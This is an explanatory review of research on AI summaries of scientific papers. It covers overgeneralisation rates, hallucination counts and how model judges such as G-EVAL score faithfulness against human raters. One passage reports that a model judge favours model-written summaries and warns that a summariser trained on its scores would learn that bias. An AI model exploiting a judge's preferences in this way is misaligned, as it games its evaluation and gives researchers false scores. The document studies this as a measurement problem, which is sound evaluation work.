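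Grawitch also considers the abstract too narrow a standard, because authors interpret their results more freely in the discussion section. Thelwall (2026) offers some evidence against this in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, which used an open-weight OpenAI model to rate how strongly about 14,000 articles stated their main result in each section. In six of the eight journals, the discussion made the weakest claim. In the other two, which cover the social sciences and humanities, the sections were about equal. The ratings come from one model, cover a single publisher, and measure the strength of claims rather than their scope. Still, they suggest that a summary that goes beyond the abstract will often go beyond the discussion too. The summarising models also overgeneralised when their summaries were compared with the full article.

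### Models from 2026

All ten models are now old. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same shifts, but he used only one text, the 2025 paper itself. Two larger studies cover newer models, although neither repeats the original count.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty, which is related to scope but distinct from it. Removing "may" from "Velorin may help adults with mild asthma" makes the claim more certain, while removing "mild" makes it broader. Five models reworked 500 academic abstracts in tasks that included summarising, and a model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each original with its rewritten version. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The researchers have not yet validated the judge against human judgements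 on whole abstracts.

On single sentences, the judge matched the average human rating better than a typical individual did, but people agreed poorly with one another (alpha of about 0.25). When larger models rewrote single findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% of the findings more certain, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for 50%. GPT-5.4 did so for 15% but made about twice as many less certain, so the bias toward certainty is not universal.

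*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines reports that draw on many sources. A model judge scored each main conclusion from 1 (matches the evidence) to 5, where 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially too strong or too broad. On the largest set of questions, the judge gave scores of 3 or more to 27% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% by Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% by Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, since a human annotator confirmed only 62% of the flagged conclusions in a sample. Combining sources is also harder than summarising one paper.

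Together, these studies suggest that models from 2026 still overgeneralise, but the 2025 percentages should not be applied to them. The 2025 advice to prefer Claude should not be applied either, because Claude models overstated findings more than some competitors in both newer studies.

### Asking for accuracy, and temperature

In the 2025 study, most models overgeneralised more when given the accuracy prompt. The table gives the net percentage of the 100 medical abstracts that each model overgeneralised.

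| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Overall, the accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a generalised conclusion by 1.9, while the systematic prompt had no significant effect. DeepSeek's rise of 41 points is far too large to be chance, but Claude's fall of seven points could be. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may work like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one, but they did not test this explanation.

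More specific instructions have worked better. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. In news rewriting, the share of findings whose certainty changed fell from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty made increases in certainty about as rare as decreases.

Singha Roy and colleagues gave two models instructions on matching their claims to the evidence. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 44%. It fell to 25% when the model also received the full text of its sources, only 2% of which it had originally opened. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share fell from 29% to 26% with the instructions alone and to 12% with the full text as well. Telling a model what to preserve and giving it the whole paper seems more useful than asking it to be accurate. The newer models may also follow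 instructions better.

Studies disagree about whether lowering the temperature helps. Peters and Chin-Yee generated 400 summaries at temperature 0 and found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, so they recommend 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased changes in certainty in all five of their models, mostly towards more certainty. Both results can be right, since the models and measures differ, and a temperature of 0 helps only if the model's most probable wording is cautious.

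### Why a judge may call a broader claim "supported"

Suppose a model judge has to decide whether the velorin abstract supports the sentence "Velorin reduces night-time symptoms in people with asthma". The abstract names the same drug and symptoms, and reports a change in the same direction. Nothing in it contradicts the sentence, which only leaves out the words "84 adults", "mild" and "twelve weeks".

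"Support" is also ambiguous. A trial in 84 adults is evidence for the general statement, but the abstract neither states nor implies that velorin works for everyone with asthma. A faithful summary contains only what the paper states or implies, so a judge that accepts any claim the paper provides evidence for will pass most overgeneralisations. Generic statements are especially easy to pass because they allow exceptions. "Children like sweets" is true even though some children don't, so a restriction in the paper rarely refutes a generic statement in the summary.

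Singha Roy and colleagues also argue that a claim in a report with many sources can be too strong even when every cited document supports it. Their method therefore searches the documents twice, once for evidence that supports the claim and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it, and gives the judge both sets.

Another approach is to ask the judge narrower questions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist with six questions on certainty, such as whether the summary omits hedges like "may" or presents a preliminary finding as established fact. The velorin sentence could pass most of them, because the abstract has no hedge to omit. To catch it, a judge would need a question about scope, such as whether the summary's conclusion covers the same patients, dose and length of treatment as the paper's.

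## How often summaries of papers contain errors

Published counts of errors in summaries of scientific papers range from none to at least one in every summary checked. Much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers counted and what evidence they accepted. A figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the source text, the model that wrote the summaries, the unit counted, and who or what judged the errors.

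### An early count by hand

August, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Audience*, studied how readers with different backgrounds respond to plain-language summaries, and checked the summaries for errors before showing them to anyone. They chose ten research papers that had been popular on Reddit's science forum. A science writer picked out sentences from each paper that answered five questions, such as what the researchers found and what the limitations were. In July 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrote these extracts at two levels of difficulty. Each summary had six short sections, counting the title, for a total of 120 texts.

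One of the researchers labelled 22 of the 120 texts (18%) as containing hallucinated content. Nine added something incorrect. For example, one linked eating nuts to asthma, although the paper was about nuts and neuropsychological development. Five reversed a finding. In one of these, GPT-3 wrote that playing video games for longer can make people more aggressive, but the study had found that it did not. Three added something correct, such as an explanation of why feeling pain is useful.

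These three types add up to 17 texts, five short of the total of 22. The labels were mutually exclusive, so overlap can't explain the difference, and the paper does not account for the other five texts. Its main text reports 14 texts with incorrect information, which matches the nine false additions plus the five reversals. The error rate is therefore 12% if only those 14 texts count, 14% if the correct additions also count, and 18% if the five unexplained texts count too.

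The choice between counting sections and counting complete summaries matters even more. The 120 texts were sections of 20 complete summaries. The 22 flagged sections could all have come from four summaries, or each of the 20 could have had at least one, so between 20% and 100% of the complete summaries had hallucinated content.

In May 2023, August and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in a further experiment and found no factually incorrect texts. They suggest that the newer model may be more accurate, but the task had changed too. They gave GPT-3.5 one sentence at a time and told it to explain details instead of removing them and to add any background the reader needed. Its simplest summaries averaged about 1,000 words, twice the length of the extracts, so much of the extra text must have been explanation that the extracts did not contain. This result covers only false statements, and a count of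 unsupported claims would probably have been well above zero.

### Human summaries against five models from 2026

An error rate for AI summaries is easier to interpret alongside the rate for human summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five datasets. Three contain Chinese novels, news reports and EU laws. The two scientific datasets are SciNews, which pairs research papers with news articles that present them to the public, and VISTA, which pairs recorded conference talks with the abstracts of the papers presented.

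For each of 1,820 sources, 300 of them from SciNews, three crowd workers read the source and six summaries without knowing who or what had written the summaries. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. Of 787 applicants, 167 qualified for the work by coming close to an expert's ratings on a trial set.

Human summaries ranked above model summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and collection. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence.

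The models might have seen the published human summaries during training, so the researchers also paid 81 people to write 120 new ones without AI tools. With the new summaries, the human lead on faithfulness grew in every collection, including from 0.37 to 0.45 points for SciNews. Better prompts narrowed the gap but didn't close it. On a subset of 120 sources, human summaries won 74% of comparisons on faithfulness when the models received a one-sentence instruction, 68% with a detailed prompt, and 64% when each model reviewed and corrected its own draft.

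The five models then served as judges, with each model's ratings of its own summaries left out. They favoured the human summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, slightly more than the crowd workers had. On SciNews, human summaries led on faithfulness by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 for the longest third, which fits the earlier evidence that models handle long inputs less well.

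Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also applied four claim-checking methods: FaStFact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore. Each splits a summary into atomic claims and looks for evidence for them, and the score is roughly the share of claims that the evidence supports. GPT-5.4 checked the claims against both the source document and web pages. On average, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' summaries. Crowd workers and model judges also rated the human summaries higher.

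### When only the paper counts as evidence

The result for SciNews changed when the researchers turned off web search, so that the source document had to support each claim. The table gives the average score across the four methods.

| Collection | Human summaries | Average of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels (CNNSum) | 0.843 | 0.780 |
| Papers and news articles (SciNews) | 0.689 | 0.741 |
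| News reports (DiverseSumm) | 0.816 | 0.751 |
| Conference talks (VISTA) | 0.798 | 0.734 |
| EU laws (EurLexSum) | 0.850 | 0.787 |

On SciNews, the human score was lower than every model's. When web evidence was allowed again, the human score recovered to about its level on the other collections.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues attribute this to how people write about science for the public. A journalist covering the velorin trial might add that asthma narrows the airways. If the paper doesn't mention this, a check against the paper alone counts the statement as unsupported, even though it is true and helps the reader. The models added less of this background and followed the order of the paper more closely.

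About 26% of the models' claims had no support in the paper, compared with 31% of the journalists', so the models were more faithful if faithfulness means support from the source. Yet crowd workers rated the human summaries as more faithful on the same collection. Perhaps they did not regard ordinary explanations as errors, or a few serious distortions bothered them more than many harmless additions. The ratings can't distinguish between these possibilities because each is a single score out of five.

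The researchers reserve the term "genuine hallucination" for a claim that no credible source supports. This standard is reasonable for SciNews, where the prompt invited the models to explain technical terms, but it is too lenient for a summary meant to report what a paper found. If another trial had found that velorin improves lung function, a summary that wrongly attributed that result to this trial could avoid being counted as a genuine hallucination because a web page about the other trial supported the claim.

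Checking the human summaries by web search could also be circular, because the summaries in SciNews are published news articles and a search could return the article itself or a press release with the same content. This may explain some of the recovery in the human score.

The SciNews finding that models are more faithful than people does not hold for all scientific summaries. In VISTA, the human summaries were the authors' own abstracts, and they were more faithful than the models' summaries even when the transcript of the talk was the only evidence. An abstract has little room for background, and its authors know the work.

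### Why other studies favour the models

By contrast, Islam and Oussalah (2026), in *A framework for evaluating factual consistency in automated text summarization*, found that models consistently did better than human writers. They tested eight models on five collections, including scientific literature, and scored the summaries with automatic measures such as FActScore and AlignScore. The models' summaries contained 2 to 10 times as many atomic facts as the human-written ones, with comparable or higher accuracy.

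*Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) also favoured the models, reporting that readers preferred their summaries and that these contained fewer hallucinations than the human references. The age of the models can't explain the conflict, because the later comparison, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, was less favourable to models.

The rule about evidence explains only part of this, since human summaries led in four of the five collections above even when only the source counted as evidence.

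The choice of human summaries for comparison probably matters at least as much. Almost any careful model would beat the BBC's one-sentence summaries, most of which included information that wasn't in their articles, but an official summary of an EU law is much harder to beat.

Studies of reader preference do not measure error rates. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with a background in machine learning compared authors' abstracts with versions that Llama 3.1 8B had either edited or written from the full paper. The readers could not reliably tell them apart, and they rated the edited versions highest. These ratings show how trustworthy an abstract seems, and an error that reads well may not lower them.

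Specialists may notice more errors. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared summaries by the specialists with those of three models. Reviewers correctly identified the expert's summary in 64% of 50 responses. Only reviewers who identified it correctly mentioned correctness or AI mistakes among their reasons. The human summaries still scored only slightly higher overall, and those by Anthropic's Sonnet were about as good.

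Length also complicates the comparison. Suppose a human summary contains 10 facts and one is wrong, while a model's summaries contain 50 facts each and are 95% accurate. The model has a lower error rate, but its summaries average 2.5 errors each. Islam and Oussalah's finding could therefore hold even if model summaries contain more errors than human ones.

### One-sentence summaries of biomedical papers

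In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) studied the shortest kind of summary. Their BiomedTLDR dataset contains 35,626 abstracts, each with a researcher's summary, usually one sentence long. These summaries come from review articles whose authors annotated their reference lists. Five open-weight models summarised the same abstracts.

The study did not count errors, but its measurements of wording help explain the results above. In the researchers' summaries, 46% of the words did not occur in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% in the models' summaries. A summary that reuses the abstract's words will usually pass a check against the abstract, so this check favors the models. Lyu and Ke point out that the researchers may also have read the full papers. If so, a checker with only the abstract would flag correct details as unsupported.

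Human summaries can also be too broad. One abstract in the collection describes a search for a gene region that affects milk production in cattle. In the annotation, the researcher wrote that the paper shows how to apply the method "in farm animals".

Although the models received a target length, most wrote far more than the researchers, whose summaries averaged 25 words. The models' averages ranged from 29 words for Gemma 3 to 153 for Qwen3. Some of the extra text was repetition, but longer summaries generally have more room for unsupported claims.

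### Models from the second half of 2026

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an error rate for summaries of scientific papers written by models released that autumn. The closest evidence comes from two studies of related tasks.

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools the full text of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe, and had each tool write a synthesis of the literature. The tools were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and Google's NotebookLM. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which synthesis, found the syntheses largely accurate but short on insight.

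The tools did much worse at judging how important the Spanish plume was to each article. They recognised all 18 articles that discussed it in substance, but they also classed 40% to 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantive discussions. Most of the statements in a synthesis can apparently be accurate even when its author, human or machine, has misjudged what many of the sources are about.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested autumn models in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, but not on summaries. In the experiment closest to summarising, models wrote paragraphs for a research paper from a sheet listing the paper's methods and results. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then counted qualifications that the sheet did not support, such as a doubt about a confounding factor that was not on the sheet.

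In discussion paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra added 0.98 such qualifications per 100 words, with at least one in every paragraph, while Claude Opus 5.5 added 0.05. This is the opposite of overgeneralisation, but a summary that adds a limitation the paper doesn't have also makes an unsupported claim. The qualifications disappeared when Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish existing paragraphs, and nobody has yet measured whether models add them when asked for a summary.

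### Why the rates do not fit on one scale

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also had each of their five models write an abstract of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* from the full text. All five abstracts contained errors, eight in total, although most of their statements were correct. Claude gave the measure of agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, when it was Krippendorff's alpha, and counted eight measures of language, when the paper has seven. GPT-5.4 named the wrong model as the closest to human quality.

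At least one of the eight errors is debatable. Gemini wrote that letting models judge their own summaries mainly raised their marks for informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers call this an inversion of their finding, because the change put some models ahead of the human writers only on coherence and conciseness. But their own figures show the largest average shift on faithfulness, 0.14 points, compared with 0.08 for coherence and 0.07 for conciseness. If researchers can mark a defensible reading of their own paper as an error, other judges will do so too.

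The table sets these counts beside Peters and Chin-Yee's figures for overgeneralisation.

| Study | Source text | Model | Unit | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August and colleagues | Extracts from 10 papers | GPT-3 | Section of a summary | One researcher | 18% with hallucinated content |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | 100 medical abstracts | ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek | Summary | Human coders | 26–73% overgeneralised (net) |
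| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, SciNews | Full papers | Five models from 2026 | Atomic claim | GPT-5.4, four methods | About 26% without support in the paper |
| Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, own paper | One full paper | The same five | Summary | The paper's authors | 5 of 5 with an error |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues | 102 full papers | Three tools from summer 2026 | Passing mention | Comparison with a published review | 40–79% misclassified |
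| Liao and colleagues | Fact sheets from 16 papers | GPT-6 Astra | 100 words of discussion | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.98 unsupported qualifications |

Two studies with the same source, model and unit could still report different error rates because they used different judges. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports that models caught subtle inconsistencies that human annotators had missed, even where the labels came from a majority vote of several experts. A count by one person, like the one for GPT-3, may therefore be too low. The paper also warns that people who see a model's reasons may change their verdicts because of them, so adding a model does more than remove human oversights.

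The error rate also depends on which types of error are counted. For *PERCS* (2025), a collection of biomedical summaries for different audiences, two physicians checked each summary for 11 types of error in four groups. Hallucinations were one group, and the others included omissions and poor readability. A total across all 11 types would therefore include errors from summaries that contained no unsupported claim.

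The rates of 18% for GPT-3 and 26% for the models of 2026 don't show that models have become less accurate, because they were measured differently. The 18% is a share of short sections that one person checked for hallucinated content. The 26% is a share of individual claims, and it includes correct explanations that the prompt had invited. To learn whether newer models make fewer errors, researchers would have to give old and new models the same papers and have the same judges check the summaries claim by claim.

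## How G-EVAL produces a score, and its first test against human raters

Comparing old and new summarisers claim by claim, with the same judges throughout, would take a lot of expert time, and G-EVAL is a substitute that takes less. Liu and colleagues designed it to score generated text on any quality a user can describe in words, without comparing the text to a human-written reference. They tested it on four qualities of news summaries: consistency (their term for faithfulness), coherence (how well the sentences fit together), fluency (the quality of the individual sentences) and relevance (how well the summary selects the important content).

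### The prompt

The judge is an ordinary language model with no extra training. Its prompt opens with a task description, which says that the model will receive a summary of a news article and must rate it on one quality. The description includes an instruction to keep the document open while reviewing, as a human rater would.

The criterion comes next. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) reprints the one for consistency. It defines consistency as "the factual alignment between the summary and the summarized source" and adds that a consistent summary "contains only statements that are entailed by the source document". A final sentence mentions penalising hallucinated facts. Under this strict definition, even a correct addition, such as the year 2016 in the summary about the London mayoral election, counts as an error.

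The criterion sets a scale from 1 to 5 but does not define each score. If one of a summary's ten claims is unsupported, the prompt does not indicate whether the summary should get a 4 or a 2.

The judge model writes the third part. Liu and colleagues gave it the task description and the criterion, followed by the heading "Evaluation Steps", and let it continue. For consistency, it wrote three steps: identify the main facts and details in the article, check the summary for factual errors that the article does not support, and assign a score. Liu and colleagues call this automatic chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought usually refers to a model's written reasoning about a particular problem. G-EVAL's steps are more like a standing instruction, because the model writes them before it is given any summary and the same steps go into every prompt for that quality.

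The second step also loosens the criterion slightly. Adding a true statement, such as that asthma narrows the airways, violates the criterion but is not a factual error, so a model that follows the second step literally could let it pass. The prompt contains both instructions, and the score doesn't show which one the model followed.

The prompt ends with the source text, the summary and a short form. The form has a heading that specifies scores only, then the word "Consistency" followed by a colon. The model fills in a number and gives no reasons.

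### From twenty answers to one score

Liu and colleagues saw two problems with using that number directly. On some tasks the model gives nearly everything the same score, such as 3. It also tends to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many summaries tie. They therefore use the probability that the model assigns to each possible score. If the possible scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and the model gives score *s*ᵢ the probability *p*(*s*ᵢ), the final score is

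score = Σ *p*(*s*ᵢ) × *s*ᵢ.

A model that gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4 thus produces a score of 4.4.

GPT-3.5 supplied these probabilities, but GPT-4 did not at the time. For GPT-4, Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1, which draws answers according to the model's own probabilities. They took the share of the 20 answers that gave each score as that score's estimated probability. The table shows how this works for two invented summaries.

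| Score | Answers for summary A | Answers for summary B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Final score | 3.85 | 4.10 |

Summary A's average score is (2 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 9 × 4 + 5 × 5)/20 = 77/20, or 3.85. Summary B's is 82/20, or 4.1. The most common answer for both is 4, so a judge that reported only that answer would score them equally, while averaging ranks B higher.

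The order of the two summaries is uncertain, however. The difference between their scores is about 0.25, and so is its standard error, the typical amount the difference would vary if the model scored both summaries again. If the shares in the table were the model's exact probabilities, a fresh set of 20 answers for each summary would put A ahead of B about 13% of the time. Halving the standard error would take 80 answers per summary. Reading the probabilities directly removes this sampling noise but does not correct mistakes in the model's judgement.

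The temperature also affects the scores. Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts*, which describes a revised version of G-EVAL, gives the temperature as 2. If that is not a misprint, Summary A would score 3.70 on average instead of 3.85, because a temperature of 2 makes unlikely answers more common. Chiang and Lee ran G-EVAL with ChatGPT and found that its linear correlation with human ratings of consistency was 0.37 at a temperature of 1, 0.26 at 0.7 and 0.29 at 0.3.

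Even a perfectly stable score of 3.85 would not show whether a summary contains an unsupported claim, or which claim it is. Ten answers of 3 and ten of 5 also give the same final score as twenty answers of 4, although the split suggests that something in the summary is in doubt.

### The yes-or-no prompt

The appendix to the G-EVAL paper contains a separate prompt for hallucinations, with no scale or evaluation steps. It opens with a question about whether the summary contains "untruthful or misleading facts that are not supported by the source text", then presents the source and the summary, and ends with "Does the summary contain factual inconsistency?" Liu and colleagues do not explain how they turned the answers into scores. One natural way is to use the probability of "yes", so that 6 "yes" answers out of 20 would give a score of 0.3.

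This wording is more lenient than the criterion for consistency, since a statement fails only if it is unsupported and also untrue or misleading. The year 2016 would therefore pass. A single answer for the whole text also doesn't distinguish minor errors from serious ones in a long summary. A summary with a wrong decimal place and one with a made-up result should both get a "yes".

A model that is good at yes-or-no verdicts may not be equally good at giving scores. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters in *SLMJury*. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best at deciding whether answers to mathematical, scientific and general questions were correct, but ranked ninth at scoring conversations from 1 to 5. This evidence is indirect because the two tasks differed in more than whether the model gave a verdict or a score, and the reference scores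 for the conversations came from larger models, not people.

### Two sets of human ratings

For their main test on summaries, Liu and colleagues used the ratings from *SummEval* (2020), which covers 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each summarised by 16 systems. Five crowd workers and three experts, who had written papers or a thesis on summarisation, rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on the four qualities. G-EVAL's prompt uses the same definition of consistency that these raters used, so the judge and the humans had nearly the same instructions.

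The human ratings are an unreliable standard. In the first round, agreement among the experts (alpha) was only 0.41. They then re-examined their largest disagreements while able to see each other's scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. The crowd workers' alpha was 0.49, but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. A judge therefore can't agree closely with both groups, and Liu and colleagues don't specify which group's ratings they used.

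The second test used the QAGS data, ratings that Wang and colleagues had collected for their method of the same name, which compares answers to questions. Three crowd workers read each article and marked every sentence of its summary as consistent or inconsistent. The majority decided each sentence, and the summary's score was the share of consistent sentences. The data cover 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 summaries from XSum, the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues also used. For the XSum articles, Wang and colleagues put the journalists' introductory sentences back at the top so that the raters could see details found only there, such as first names.

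### Results on SummEval

Liu and colleagues calculated rho for the 16 summaries of each article separately, then averaged the 100 values. This measures how well a judge ranks summaries of the same article. Some other studies calculate one correlation across all 1,600 summaries, so their figures are not directly comparable with these. The table gives the results for consistency.

| Method | Rho with human ratings of consistency |
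|---|---|
| ROUGE (word pairs) | 0.187 |
| BARTScore | 0.382 |
| G-EVAL with GPT-3.5 | 0.386 |
| GPT-4, bare request for a score | 0.421 |
| UniEval | 0.446 |
| GPTScore | 0.449 |
| G-EVAL with GPT-4, without the self-written steps | 0.493 |
| G-EVAL with GPT-4, without probabilities | 0.501 |
| G-EVAL with GPT-4 | 0.507 |

UniEval is a smaller model that answers a question about each quality. BARTScore measures the probability that BART assigns to the summary itself, and GPTScore does the same with GPT-3.5.

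G-EVAL with GPT-4 had the highest correlation, but most of its advantage came from the model and the written instructions. With GPT-3.5, the same method did worse than UniEval. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a score from 1 to 5 without a task description, criterion or steps, rho was 0.421. Adding the description and criterion, but not the steps, raised rho to 0.493. The two features that distinguish G-EVAL from a well-written prompt added little on this quality, with the steps contributing 0.014 and the probabilities 0.006.

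Gains this small may be noise. Microsoft repeated the test with revised prompts on two versions of GPT-4 that differed in the length of text they could accept, and rho for consistency was 0.52 with one and 0.49 with the other. A change of version that should be irrelevant to short news articles thus moved the result by more than the steps or the probabilities had. (The repeat was not fully independent, since G-EVAL itself comes from Microsoft.)

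Chiang and Lee tested the self-written steps on ChatGPT, measuring linear correlation across the whole dataset. The steps raised the correlation for consistency from 0.33 to 0.37 but lowered it for fluency from 0.36 to 0.32. Chiang and Lee point out that the steps often just paraphrase the criterion, so one would expect a modest and uneven effect.

Asking the model to explain its score helped much more. Without the steps, the correlation for consistency was 0.47 when ChatGPT gave a score and then an explanation, and 0.54 when it wrote an analysis first. The first result is odd because a model writes from left to right, so the score can't depend on an explanation that comes after it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its score gives one that is easier to defend. They did not test this idea, but their advice to ask for an explanation is well supported for ChatGPT. An explanation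 also gives the user something to check.

### An average that does not match its table

G-EVAL's published table gives a rho of 0.582 for coherence, 0.507 for consistency, 0.506 for fluency and 0.547 for relevance, an average of 0.536. The most quoted average, which the toolmaker Confident AI still cites, is 0.514. Microsoft lists fluency as 0.455, apparently from an earlier version of the paper, but even with that figure the average would be 0.523.

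Chiang and Lee also could not reproduce the preprint's results, even with the code and GPT-4 answers that Liu and colleagues had released. They noticed that the released prompt for fluency used a scale from 1 to 3, whereas the human raters had used 1 to 5.

These discrepancies do not change the main comparison, because UniEval's average of 0.474 is lower than all three possible values for G-EVAL's average. For the consistency rating, Chiang and Lee's recalculated tau was 0.419, close to the 0.425 in the final paper. The average is a poor figure to quote for faithfulness, because three of its four parts measure something else.

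### Results on QAGS

G-EVAL with GPT-4 had a mean rho of 0.611 across the two halves of QAGS, ahead of UniEval at 0.575 and BARTScore at 0.420. The separate results for each half are more informative than the mean. In the table, *r* is Pearson's linear correlation, which depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

| Method | CNN/Daily Mail, *r* | CNN/Daily Mail, rho | XSum, *r* | XSum, rho |
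|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.184 | 0.159 |
| UniEval | 0.682 | 0.662 | 0.461 | 0.488 |
| G-EVAL with GPT-3.5 | 0.477 | 0.516 | 0.211 | 0.406 |
| G-EVAL with GPT-4 | 0.631 | 0.685 | 0.558 | 0.537 |

On the CNN and Daily Mail half, BARTScore and UniEval both beat G-EVAL on *r*, and all three were about equal on rho. These summaries copy much of their wording from the article. Copied text is usually faithful, and a language model also assigns it high probability, so BARTScore's simple approach works well. BARTScore nearly fails on XSum, where the summaries use freer wording, while G-EVAL with GPT-4 showed a much smaller drop in correlation. The XSum result is more relevant to summaries by current models, which reword most of what they report. It is also probably the paper's best evidence that a general language model can check meaning instead of wording.

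### What a correlation near 0.5 permits

A judge with a rho of 0.5 can still make serious mistakes. Suppose a person ranks five summaries from 1 (best) to 5, and the judge ranks the same summaries 1, 4, 2, 5 and 3. Rho is then 0.5 and tau is 0.4, close to G-EVAL's 0.507 and 0.425 for consistency. Both rank the same summary first, but the judge ranks the person's worst summary third, above the person's second choice. A researcher who used the judge to discard the two worst summaries would discard the person's second choice and keep the worst one.

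These errors tend to cancel out when a researcher compares two systems' average scores over hundreds of summaries, provided the judge does not favour one system, but not when someone is deciding whether to trust a single summary.

Part of the gap between a rho of 0.507 and a perfect 1 may come from ties in the human ratings rather than the judge's mistakes. In the experts' ratings, 14 of the 17 systems listed averaged above 4.6 out of 5 for consistency, and the other three averaged 4.25, 3.40 and 3.27, so most summaries tied at or near the top. Suppose people give 13 summaries of an article a 5 and three others lower, different scores. A judge that puts those three at the bottom in the right order, but gives all 16 summaries different scores, gets a rho of only 0.68 because it separates the 13 that people had tied.

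However, a judge can get a respectable correlation on such data mainly by recognising the output of three weak systems. One was OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019 and not trained for the task. Judging current models' summaries of papers requires a different skill, finding one unsupported claim in an otherwise accurate summary, and the correlation for consistency is weak evidence of that skill.

SummEval is still a common test. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used it to compare the human raters with 17 open-weight judges of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the summary's overall quality, the rater's strictness and the criterion being rated. A summary counted as hard to judge on a criterion if its ratings were further than usual from these predictions. For consistency, 75% of the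 summaries were hard for the model judges and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for people.

Model judges thus seem most erratic on consistency, the quality that matters most for hallucination. Very small models are not the whole explanation, because the gap for consistency was still 26 percentage points when Cong and colleagues kept only judges with at least 7 billion parameters and compared them with the experts alone. The two groups now ranked the summaries' overall quality fairly similarly (rho of 0.69). However, a large distance from the prediction can mean that the statistical model fits badly, not that the summary is hard to judge. The study also included no judge as large as the leading commercial models.

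### A preference for summaries written by a model

Liu and colleagues also tested whether G-EVAL is biased towards machine-written text. They used a collection of news articles that freelance writers and GPT-3.5 had both summarised, and grouped the pairs of summaries by whether people had preferred the human one, preferred GPT-3.5's or rated them equal. G-EVAL with GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries a higher average score in all three groups, even when people had preferred the human ones. The differences were small, with all the averages between 3.75 and 4.

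The paper offers two possible reasons. First, good summaries are hard to compare, and the people who compared them agreed barely more than expected by chance (alpha = 0.07). Second, a model judging a summary may use the same criteria for quality as the model that wrote it.

The first reason can explain only part of the result. If people's preferences were almost random, the three groups would contain much the same mix of summaries, and a judge that generally preferred GPT-3.5 would show that preference in all of them. This doesn't explain why the judge preferred GPT-3.5. A shared idea of quality would explain it, but the judge would also prefer the GPT-3.5 summaries if they were slightly better by the written criteria. The human comparisons, with an alpha of 0.07, are too inconsistent to show which explanation is right, and Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

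The G-EVAL paper warns that the judge's bias towards model-written summaries could reinforce itself if developers trained a summariser on its scores, because the summariser would learn the judge's preferences. The bias does not seem to be universal. The five model judges in the 2026 comparison of human and machine summaries mostly favoured the human ones. Later studies have examined self-preference and the repeatability of scores more closely.

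### Token probabilities in current use

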